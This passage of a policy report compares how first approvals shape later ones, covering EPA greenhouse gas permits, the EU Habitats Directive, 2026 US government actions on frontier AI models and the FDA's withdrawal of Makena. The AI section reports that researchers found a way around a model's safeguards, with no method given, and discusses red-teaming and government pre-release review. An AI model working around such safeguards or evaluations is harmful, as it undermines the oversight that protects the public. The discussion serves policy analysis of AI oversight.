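Two years later the Austrian steelmaker voestalpine applied to build a similar plant near Corpus Christi. Its consultants, ERM (2013), searched the clearinghouse and found four entries: Nucor's original permit, a 2012 revision of it, a permit for a Minnesota furnace that bakes ore pellets, and a 2007 Minnesota permit with no greenhouse gas limit. Only Nucor's entries gave a limit per tonne of iron, so the list had no comparable limit from another plant. ERM proposed a limit of 13 million BTU per tonne and described how to measure it in almost the same words as Nucor's permit.

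The EPA itself decided this application because it had taken over greenhouse gas permits in Texas in May 2011. The regional office responsible had criticised the figure of 13 in Louisiana, but the EPA's *Statement of Basis* (2014) for the voestalpine plant adopted 13. The final permit followed in June (EPA, 2014).

Several signs suggest that the office copied the number instead of calculating its own. The EPA's own document gives a typical figure of 10.4 gigajoules per tonne for gas-based plants, or a range of 10.5 to 14.5. The limit of 13 million BTU is 13.7 gigajoules, which is well above the typical figure even after subtracting a tenth for the way published figures count energy. Much of Louisiana's case for 13 also rested on the iron that Nucor wanted to make. Nucor had meanwhile replaced the gas reformer in its design with a heater and kept the same limit.

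The dates are stronger evidence. Louisiana had promised to judge the limit by results, but Nucor's plant began production only in early 2014, about a year after voestalpine applied and a few months before the EPA published its draft. Under both permits, gas use is measured over twelve months, so nobody could have had a full year's result from Nucor's plant when the EPA approved voestalpine's. By the test from the model of waiting, the EPA was copying.

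The EPA did add a cap in tons, which voestalpine had offered and Louisiana had refused to set. The draft allowed about 1.8 million tons of carbon dioxide for the whole site, but the plant would emit only roughly 1.5 million if it ran at its full capacity of 2.2 million tons a year and used exactly 13 million BTU per tonne. Although the cap made the conditions formally stricter, the gas limit copied from Nucor would constrain the plant first.

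Carbon capture was not required the second time either. The EPA noted that no commercial plant of this kind had used it, which was true partly because Louisiana had not required it of Nucor. It then rejected capture on cost, at $339 per ton. That figure is seriously flawed because the calculation divides the entire cost of building the capture equipment, about $149 million, by the carbon dioxide captured in a single year. Spreading the cost over 20 years at 7% interest brings the total to about $76 per ton. The EPA might have rejected capture at that price as well, since the nearest pipeline was 220 miles away. But it called the applicant's estimate credible, and the $339 figure remains in the record, where later applicants can find it.

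### Gas-fired power stations

The Lower Colorado River Authority, a public utility in Texas, applied to replace a 37-year-old generating unit with a modern one that burns natural gas. The EPA proposed the permit in September 2011 and received no public comments in the following month, according to its *Announcement of a Final Decision* (2011). In November it issued the permit, the first for greenhouse gases in Texas, and praised the utility's efficient new equipment when announcing it (EPA, 2011). The permit allowed 920 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity.

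Permit offices across the country soon issued more permits with greenhouse gas limits. Mondaq's *The Federal Nexus in EPA GHG Permitting* gives an early count of over sixteen. In October 2014, EPA (2014) listed eleven gas-fired stations with such limits in its review of a proposed plant at Brownsville, Texas. All eleven met the test through energy efficiency, and none had to capture carbon. The table leaves out one of the eleven, whose limit covers fuel rather than emissions.

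| Plant | Year | Pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Side, Utah | 2011 | 950 |
| Lower Colorado River Authority, Texas | 2011 | 920 |
| Palmdale, California (with solar panels or mirrors on site) | 2011 | 774 |
| Pioneer Valley, Massachusetts | 2012 | 895 |
| Deer Park and Channel, Texas (two plants) | 2012 | 920 |
| La Paloma, Texas | 2013 | 909–934 |
| FGE, Texas | 2014 | 899 |
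| Pinecrest, Texas | 2014 | 909–942 |
| Victoria, Texas | 2014 | 940 |

The limits did not tighten over time. Under the top-down method, the limit of 895 that Massachusetts set in 2012 should have become the figure to match, yet two of the three Texas plants from 2014 were allowed to emit more than the first Texas plant from 2011. The comparison is rough because the plants differ in size and the offices did not all measure electricity in the same way.

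Precedent explains less here than it did for iron. EPA's *Statement of Basis* (2014) for the FGE plant describes how the company arrived at its limit by starting from the efficiency of its chosen turbine, then adding 3.3% in case the finished plant fell short of its design, 6% for wear and 3% for the ageing of other equipment. Two companies that buy similar turbines and follow this procedure will get similar limits even if neither has seen the other's permit. The procedure also explains why the limits stayed flat, since a review that begins with the applicant's own turbine gives the company little reason to buy a better one.

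The earlier permits did influence what the EPA measured. FGE could have stated its efficiency with or without the extra burners that boost output at peak times, and it left them out to be consistent with other recent permits. So precedent led the gas plants to use the same measure, but they had the same number because of engineering. The second iron plant took both the measure and the number from the first.

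The iron and gas cases together are a fair test of whether similar outcomes come from similar projects rather than from precedent. If project similarity alone explained the outcomes, the numbers in the permits would change when the projects differ. They do change among gas plants, by a few percent from one turbine to the next, but the number for iron stayed at 13 through a redesign, a change of company and a change of permit office.

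Central guidance is another rival explanation, especially for the choice of efficiency over capture. EPA's *PSD and Title V Permitting Guidance for Greenhouse Gases* (2011) came out that March, two months after Nucor's permit, but an earlier version had appeared in November 2010. EPA's question-and-answer document, *Clean Air Act Permitting for Greenhouse Gases*, stresses efficiency and describes carbon capture as promising but at an early stage. An accompanying EPA fact sheet states that decisions remain specific to each state and project, and that the guidance prescribes no technology for any type of plant. Offices that followed this advice would have favoured efficiency even if Nucor had never applied.

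Capture was also expensive for power stations. FGE put it at $1,508 million, on top of about $1,500 million for the plant. Tenaska, the applicant for Brownsville, estimated $596 million on top of $500 million for the plant. A gas plant in Massachusetts had captured 365 tons a day from 1991 to 2005, but FGE's plant would emit about 16,000 tons a day.

### Working from the last file

Permit offices with few staff have a reason to reuse text, and the Texas permits include an example. The EPA's review of FGE's plant estimated that capture would add about $1,535 million to the cost and priced pipelines of 25 and 100 miles, the distances in FGE's application. Seven months later, the same office reviewed Tenaska's plant, which was half the size and 106 miles from the nearest possible storage site. A footnote in that review still refers to a capture cost of $1,535 million and a pipeline of 25 to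 100 miles.

The slip did not change the result, because Tenaska's own figures also put the cost of capture above that of the plant. Like the FDA's rush before deadlines, it reflects how people work when they have many files to finish. The office had taken over an entire state's greenhouse gas permits at a few months' notice.

A more important passage appears in nearly the same words in the reviews of voestalpine, FGE and Tenaska. In it, the EPA says it is still considering whether carbon capture is technically feasible at the plant, assumes for this permit that it is, and then rejects it on cost. This was a sensible way to save work each time, but the agency put off the same technical question in every review, so no answer ever entered the clearinghouse.

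This is a weakness in a system that relies on earlier permits to raise the standard. A company has no reason to volunteer for an expensive technology, and an office has little reason to insist on one when the precedents show that no other office required it. The top-down method works well once someone, perhaps a state with stricter politics or a company with a subsidy, has built the first clean plant, but it does much less to get that plant built.

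### The permit duty after 2014

A week after the EPA issued voestalpine's permit, the Supreme Court held in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that the agency could not require a permit because of greenhouse gases alone. The EPA could still demand the best available technology for these gases from plants that needed a permit for other pollutants, as voestalpine's did.

The legal basis for the remaining duty to limit greenhouse gases in permits weakened in February 2026, when the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that the gases endanger public health. Greenhouse gases entered the permit programme because the EPA had set standards for them in car exhaust, and those standards depended on the finding. If the duty ends too, no one will still use the 13 in Nucor's permit or the 920 in Texas as a starting point, however many plants followed them.

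### Overriding public interest in the EU

European nature law uses an even less technical test. Under Article 6(4) of the Habitats Directive of 1992, a national authority may approve a project that damages a site in the EU's Natura 2000 network of protected areas if three conditions hold. There must be no alternative, the project must be necessary for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and the state must compensate for the damage, for example by creating habitat elsewhere. If the site contains "priority" habitats or species, those in most danger of disappearing, the state can rely only on human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, unless it first asks the European Commission for an opinion on its other reasons.

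Governments wrote this test partly to escape an early precedent. In 1991 the CJEU ruled on German dyke works in the Leybucht, a bay protected under an older law on wild birds. It held that a state could shrink such a site only on exceptional grounds, such as the danger of flooding, and that economic reasons were not enough. Fifteen months later the Habitats Directive allowed reasons "of a social or economic nature" and applied the softer test to bird sites too.

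The best-known early cases under the new wording came from Germany. In 1995 the Commission accepted the planned A20 motorway across protected river valleys in the north-east, where unemployment was high and the road formed part of a European network. In 2000 it accepted a plan to fill in part of the Mühlenberger Loch, a tidal bay on the Elbe, so that the Airbus factory in Hamburg could expand. The mudflats would be hard to restore if the jobs did not come. The Commission has responded favourably to nearly all the requests it has received since.

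A motorway is public infrastructure, while the factory belonged to a company and benefited the public through jobs and the strength of a European industry. The Commission's acceptance of the factory widened the precedent, because another government could then cite it for a private project of its own. The use of the Danish cameras expanded in a similar way, from one stadium to a league.

The high rate of approval is weak evidence of precedent, however. Governments send the Commission only projects that they already support and that affect priority sites, so the sample consists largely of big national projects expected to create jobs. The Commission's opinion does not bind governments, and a refusal would mean a public dispute with a member state. The Commission could have approved nearly all the requests for those reasons without looking at the A20 file.

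The courts have been stricter. In *Solvay* (2012), a case about building works in Belgium, the CJEU held that infrastructure for a company's management centre could not count as an imperative reason of overriding public interest. A private project can qualify only in exceptional circumstances. National authorities can therefore consult both the Commission's precedents, which are mostly approvals, and the court's stricter rulings.

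Planning offices can find the court's rulings already compiled in *Article 6 of the Habitats Directive* (Sundseth and Roth, 2014), prepared for the Commission, and the European Commission's *Managing Natura 2000 sites* (2019) explains Article 6 paragraph by paragraph. Like the French data protection standard, such texts can take the place of whichever approval came first. They also mean that a small office does not have to rely on the documents a developer chooses to enclose.

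### Legislators reset the test

In December 2022, with Russian gas supplies cut, the EU's governments adopted Regulation 2022/2577. It required authorities weighing competing interests in a particular case to presume that renewable energy plants, along with their grid connections and storage, are in the overriding public interest. The regulation was temporary, but the revised Renewable Energy Directive of 2023 extended the presumption until the EU reaches climate neutrality.

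Authorities must also presume that these plants serve public health and safety. A state may rely on those grounds at a priority site without asking the Commission for an opinion, so a wind farm there apparently no longer needs one. For renewable energy, legislators replaced the first approvals as a guide to the test and also removed the step at which the Commission would have made new ones.

This changed the test far faster than individual decisions would have. In 2021 a wind farm developer had to persuade an official that its electricity mattered enough, and could cite any similar approvals it knew of. In 2023 the official had to start by assuming that it did. Wind farms and protected sites had not changed in between, so neither the similarity of the projects nor the influence of earlier decisions can explain the shift.

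Even after the reset, a wind farm must have no suitable alternative, and the state must compensate for the damage. Governments found that the alternatives requirement could hold up projects too, since somebody can nearly always propose another site. An amending regulation adopted at the end of 2023 temporarily narrowed the comparison to alternatives that would deliver the same capacity with the same technology, in a similar time and without significantly higher costs. Developers of roads, ports and factories got no such help and still have to argue from the older decisions.

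The 2023 directive also leaves room for new first decisions because it does not define the "duly justified and specific circumstances" in which a government may switch off the presumption for certain areas or technologies.

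## The first US government decisions on frontier AI models, 2026

American officials made their first decisions on frontier AI models before they had a test to apply, whereas EU governments had made individual decisions on wind farms under a public interest test for thirty years before they changed it. In less than four weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market, let them return, and held back a model from its rival OpenAI. No statute requires a licence to release a frontier model, and ten days before the first of these decisions, President Trump had signed an order that ruled out creating such a requirement.

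### An order that rules out licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, technology policy chief at the think tank Center for American Progress, traces the order to April 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations. Officials then drafted the order to set out how the government should examine such models. Trump refused to sign the first version on 21 May. According to PBS, he told reporters that he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

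The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer could share it with other partners, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can ask whether their model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners"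 who get it next. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order therefore sets out how officials choose which models to examine. It contains no test for whether a model is safe enough to release, because officially no developer has to pass one.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

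Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the US. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in that time, so it cut off access for all users.

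Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company believed the reported weakness exposed only capabilities that other public models already had. It argued that recalling a product over one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way. It later reported that every model it tried, including its own smaller models and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could match the most serious result in the Amazon report. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

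The legal basis was also weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, identifies two grounds for the letter, the power to issue such notices and a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule behind the first power concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

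It is also doubtful whether anyone had exported anything. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the US counts as an export to her home country, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department's best reply is probably that a rival can train a copy by asking a model enormous numbers of questions, but it does not treat ordinary software as released just because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code.

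In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the department on 18 June which powers it was relying on and whether it had followed the required notice procedure. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Anthropic could get its models back without winning such a case, and it had reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company had just filed papers for a stock market listing, and that the Defense Department had already labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Schauer's point about precedents applies here: when the parties settle, a court may never review a doubtful first decision.

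### How the restrictions ended

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, listed in an attachment to his letter, to receive Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" of the models, and Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Both of these first approvals in the field removed the need for a licence instead of granting one.

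The 30 June letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reinstatement and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

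According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in building a common industry standard.

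The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the new filter can hardly be the only reason the restriction ended, because the safeguards the government had found inadequate on 12 June were already very good. The promises about future releases probably mattered at least as much. In September, Lutnick explained the decision in terms of the company. "They've done what we asked", he told Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026), adding that the administration now trusted Anthropic.

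That makes this approval hard to use as a benchmark. A second drone company can measure its drone's weight and flight hours against the first one's, but a second AI company cannot show that it has earned the same trust from the same minister.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with officials since before Fable 5 disappeared. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The request to limit the release came from two White House offices, according to Quartz (2026). About 20 partners would get the model first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

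OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick signed the letter on Mythos. Altman called it "bad news" in a public post, and the company made clear that the limits were the government's idea (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Fortune (2026) reports that the model had stayed below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, the company's highest danger category, and that people would spend two more weeks looking for weaknesses before the full launch.

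*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with executives, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July. A White House official disputed the word "cleared", telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had not given OpenAI a green light because OpenAI did not need one.

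That is legally correct, since no one had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But Anthropic had also received a request at first. Bove, citing Politico, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted calls to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic then faced a licence requirement, and OpenAI accepted its own request two weeks later. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, as it was already showing its models to the government, but it had a recent example of what could happen after a refusal.

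### What test the officials applied

Officials had no formal benchmark for these models in June because the classified one was not due until August. The reported reason for holding back GPT-5.6 was that it resembled Mythos. The 510(k) route for medical devices also compares new products with earlier ones, but resemblance reduces scrutiny there instead of increasing it.

Such a comparison also becomes outdated quickly. Once several models are as capable as Mythos, most new releases will resemble it, and officials will need another way to decide which to hold back. The comparison also doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be. The Fable decision might have settled that. If a narrow weakness that other models shared were enough for withdrawal, as Anthropic feared, hardly any later model could have passed, since, Anthropic suspects, no developer can yet make a model that resists every attempt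 to get around its safeguards.

As far as outsiders can tell, officials did not apply that standard again. They allowed the wider release of GPT-5.6 after 13 days of limited access, and OpenAI released a far more capable model in September. The strict first decision did not determine how much evidence later companies had to provide, which is a counterexample to the idea that first decisions fix the standard. It is an unusual one, because the government itself abandoned the position within three weeks.

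Staged release lasted longer, but Anthropic had already used it in April, when it released Mythos to selected organisations on its own initiative. Bove observes that the partial restoration in June mirrored that strategy. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most capable hacking tools for vetted users, and treats this as three separate decisions by the companies. In June the government added its own say in who the first users would be. The executive order had described this arrangement ten days before the Fable letter, so it is hard to credit either June decision with creating it.

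### The framework and later releases

The administration finished the framework around its deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and announced a meeting with industry for the next day, but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

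It was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, and a ban on sharing would end such checks by an independent government body.

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its "critical" category for hacking ability, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests. It then gave the model to a limited set of organisations, promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

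| Model | What the government did | Reported reason | How long the limits lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign users from 12 June | A way around its safeguards | 18 days |
| Mythos 5 | The same, then allowed listed US organisations to use it | "Diversion risks" | 14 days for those organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview from 26 June | "Mythos-like" capability | 13 days |
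| GPT-6 Astra | Made no public request | OpenAI limited access under its own policy | Days for most paying customers |

GPT-6 spent less time in limited release than GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI rates it as more dangerous. This doesn't necessarily mean that officials had relaxed. They may have tested GPT-6 during the earlier delay, since the framework gives them access before a release to partners. OpenAI may also have done in advance what officials would otherwise have requested. It describes internal and outside attempts to break GPT-6's safeguards, and considers the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. If companies now slow themselves down, the June decisions are still having an effect, but it is very hard to separate from the companies' own caution. OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 at the end of September amid security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following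 widespread security worries*).

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had also released GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 by December. The government doesn't seem to have announced a decision on any of them. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials tested these models before release, how long any testing took or what officials looked for. Approval may have become routine, or the reviews may have become private, and outsiders couldn't distinguish the two.

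It is also unclear whether other companies had to make the same promises as Anthropic. In July, Spencer Fane described the commitments as bilateral and the position of other developers as uncertain. The framework may have applied some of the commitments to all developers, particularly early access, which was already in the executive order.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not fit this arrangement well. A developer cannot release one to 20 approved customers and keep control of it, and a company outside the US has little reason to volunteer for a review by the NSA. The problem was visible with Fable, which Americans could not use for 18 days because of an ability that, by Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 also had.

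### What the administration and its critics argue

The administration argues that the system is voluntary and concerns national security. The president had rejected a draft that he thought would slow American companies, the order he signed rules out licensing, and the restrictions on Anthropic's models ended within weeks. In this view, the June letter was an emergency measure against foreign misuse, and the government simply asked OpenAI for time to test its model.

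Conner argues that no single step creates a licensing system, but that together the steps amount to one that is "voluntary" in name only. They let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries about the lack of limits. Officials could, for example, secretly make one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while its competitor's goes on sale. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

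Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the 12 June decision was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold, and that it came after customers had started to rely on the model. It calls this the worst version of a licensing system. An ordinary licensing authority makes its first decision before the product goes on sale.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a lighter arrangement. As the James Madison Institute describes it, developers would agree to share models with materially new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, so that the government could prepare for the threats. The institute notes that this needs no new law. It opposes a "regulatory choke point" because later administrations would use it for political ends. On paper, the executive order is close to this proposal. The main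 differences are that the NSA controls the threshold, that officials help choose the first users, and that developers receive every request knowing what happened to Anthropic.

Turning the requests into a binding licensing requirement would be difficult. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one without plausible legal backing. This gives the administration some reason to keep the system informal. An agency normally has to explain a change in position, but a company that has only received a request has no formal decision to challenge, and the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

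The companies' public statements are closer to the critics' view than to the government's. OpenAI said that a staggered release was not its preferred method, and that firms and officials were working before the standards were final. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the power rests on a statute and the process is transparent and fair. In its June post, it also asked for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

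### Secrecy and the companies that know the rules

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. The companies that have read it are large, and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Large developers can plan their tests and launch dates around the rules, while smaller ones don't learn the rules until officials contact them.

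The charge is plausible, but the disadvantage may be smaller than it sounds. Only very capable models should be covered, and few small companies can build one. Any developer can also ask the government whether its own model crosses the threshold. The government also has good reasons to classify parts of the benchmark, because a detailed list of hacking tests would help attackers, and developers could train a model to score just below the line. Publishing a simple numerical threshold would not solve everything either. Tech Policy Press points out that developers can get around one based on computing power, for instance by improving a model cheaply after its main training.

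None of these reasons requires the procedure to be secret. The government could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision, what a refusal means and how it chooses trusted partners, while keeping the test questions classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds no public criteria for trusted partners. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

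Secrecy also changes how a first approval can influence later ones. Officials can consult their own files, so they may still learn well from one review to the next. As in the cascade model, other developers, allied governments and independent researchers see the verdict when a model is released, but almost none of the findings.

Anthropic, the first company affected, is drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and hopes it will lead to rules for the whole industry. The first criterion is how much a weakness lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. According to Anthropic's tests, the weakness behind the June letter would score low. The criterion is sensible, because blocking an ability that everyone already has protects nobody. But if the government adopts the scale, the first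 case will have shaped the standard through the company that objected in that case, much as Galanter's repeat players shape the law by choosing what to fight for.

### Who tests the models

Of the bodies involved, only CAISI has a long public record of testing frontier models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same. But the executive order leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA's director. The Commerce Department is only one of the parties the agencies in charge had to consult, through the head of the standards institute to which CAISI belongs.

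The order does not mention CAISI, and it sets no staffing level or budget for testing models. Agencies must carry it out with money Congress has already provided. The order expands a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists but does not assign any of them to model reviews. Anthropic's account of the Fable tests does not give the number of CAISI researchers involved or the hours they had, so there is no way to compare their work with the patent examiner's 25 hours or the FDA's six months.

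The scale of the companies' own work suggests that a small public team could do little alone. OpenAI reported using 700,000 hours of time on GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, to attack its own model, GPT-5.6. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch, and outside testers, including the US government, worked on them for thousands of hours. Within days of the release, Amazon's researchers still found a weakness that the government considered serious. Some weaknesses probably appear only when many people use a model, as in Gans's argument about learning from use, and CAISI could not find these before release on any plausible budget.

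Anthropic has offered to fill part of the gap by giving government evaluators computing power and placing its own technical staff alongside them. Drug companies' fees also help pay for FDA reviews, but the FDA hires the reviewers. Evaluators who depend on the developer's engineers to run the tests could well test what those engineers think is worth testing. The risk is greatest in the first reviews, when the evaluators have no earlier work of their own for comparison.

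The 30-day limit favours approval, as time pressure does with patents. The order gives officials no power to refuse a release, and if they are slow, they lose the chance to influence it. The NSA's classified benchmark may ease this pressure, because rerunning a test on each new model takes less time than designing one from scratch. Reusing it would also keep officials testing for hacking, which is what seemed important in the summer of 2026.

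### Licensing the testers

Congress has several proposals before it, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, two recent bills that Conner names as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. The FRONTIER Act would license independent verifiers instead of models, so the government would decide which organisations are competent to examine frontier models.

The EU uses a similar method for some high-risk AI systems, which a notified body assesses before sale. Because the government would not decide on each model separately, a small public staff could concentrate on overseeing the organizations that do the checks, and it would be harder for a president to hold back one company's product.

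The first organisation to win a licence as a verifier would show later applicants how much expertise and independence is enough, and its early reports would show developers what a passing model looks like. With several verifiers, outsiders could compare how each treats similar models, which they can't do when one agency decides in secret. But developers that can choose their verifier will be tempted to pick the most lenient, and verifiers that depend on developers' fees have a reason to be lenient.

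To avoid that problem under the existing order, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models are under review. Federal agencies would still make the final decision on each model, so the political risk that licensing verifiers is meant to reduce would remain.

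The FRONTIER Act was a newly introduced bill in August 2026, and Congress could still change any of its terms. Several would determine how much the first licences matter:

- the level of risk at which a verifier must fail a model;
- who chooses the verifier and who pays it;
- whether it has to publish its findings, including the unfavourable ones;
- whether a model that passes is safe from an order like the one of 12 June.

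The last of these would matter most to a developer, because a certificate is worth little if the Commerce Department can still take the model off the market the same evening. Anthropic had already put Fable through outside testing when the department took it off the market.

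## Withdrawing an approval: how often, how fast and what cannot be undone

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in a single evening. The FDA needed more than three years to remove the drug Makena after a large trial found no benefit from it. Delay matters because withdrawing an approval ends the licence but not necessarily the harm done under it, which may be permanent or may continue through copies and stock that other people already have. The precedent can also outlast the licence if other companies have won approvals by relying on it.

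### Twelve years of Makena

In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injected hormone, for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) reports that in the main trial, fewer women gave birth before 37 weeks on the drug than on placebo. The researchers had not designed the trial to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA granted accelerated approval and required a second trial to find out.

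That trial, whose results came out in 2019, had 1,708 participants, almost four times as many as the first. It found no significant effect on illness and death among newborns. It also found no effect on early births, the outcome the approval had been based on.

In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval, and nine days later the company asked for a hearing. The agency took ten months to grant one and another fourteen to hold it, time taken up by disputes over documents, drafting questions and choosing an advisory committee. The hearing lasted three days. The committee voted 15–0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, and 14–1 that the drug should not stay on sale while the company ran another trial.

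Covis Pharma, which had bought the original maker in the meantime, argued that the second trial had enrolled the wrong women. Most lived outside the US and had a lower risk of early birth. But Americans have little reason to join a placebo trial of a drug their doctors can already prescribe, so the approval may have pushed the trial abroad. Covis also found an apparent benefit in a subgroup of 87 women, about 5% of the trial, and proposed to study such women further. The FDA's drug centre estimated another trial would take at least ten years, and argued that keeping Makena on sale would probably hinder research on better treatments.

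In March 2023 Covis agreed to withdraw the drug but asked for time to use up its stock and let women finish their treatment, according to BioPharma Dive. The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist refused and ended the approval on 6 April, the day they announced their decision. Fortune (2023) reports that the FDA had never before forced a drug approved on early data off the market, because other makers had agreed to withdraw theirs first. It had revoked approval for one use of the cancer drug Avastin in 2011, but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.

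Ending the licence did not end every use of the drug. The FDA acknowledged that some supplies were already in circulation, and pharmacies that mix medicines to order had made the hormone before 2011 and could do so again. By Covis's figures, use had fallen 45% between when the trial came out and the hearing. The drug's known risks include blood clots and allergic reactions. One study also reported more cancer among people whose mothers had taken the hormone during pregnancy. The FDA considers that evidence indeterminate, but if the risk is real, withdrawing the drug cannot remove it for people already exposed.

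### How often a failed trial ends an approval

Makena was unusual because its maker contested the withdrawal to the end. In four studies, researchers have counted what happens more generally, treating each use of a drug as a separate approval. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* (Friends of Cancer Research) covers every field of medicine. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers cancer drugs, and *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers other drugs. *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) covers only cancer approvals whose follow-up trials had failed or never finished.

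| Source | Approvals counted | Withdrawn | Time to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344, all fields, 1992–2024 | 45 (13%) | Median 3.8 years after approval for cancer drugs |
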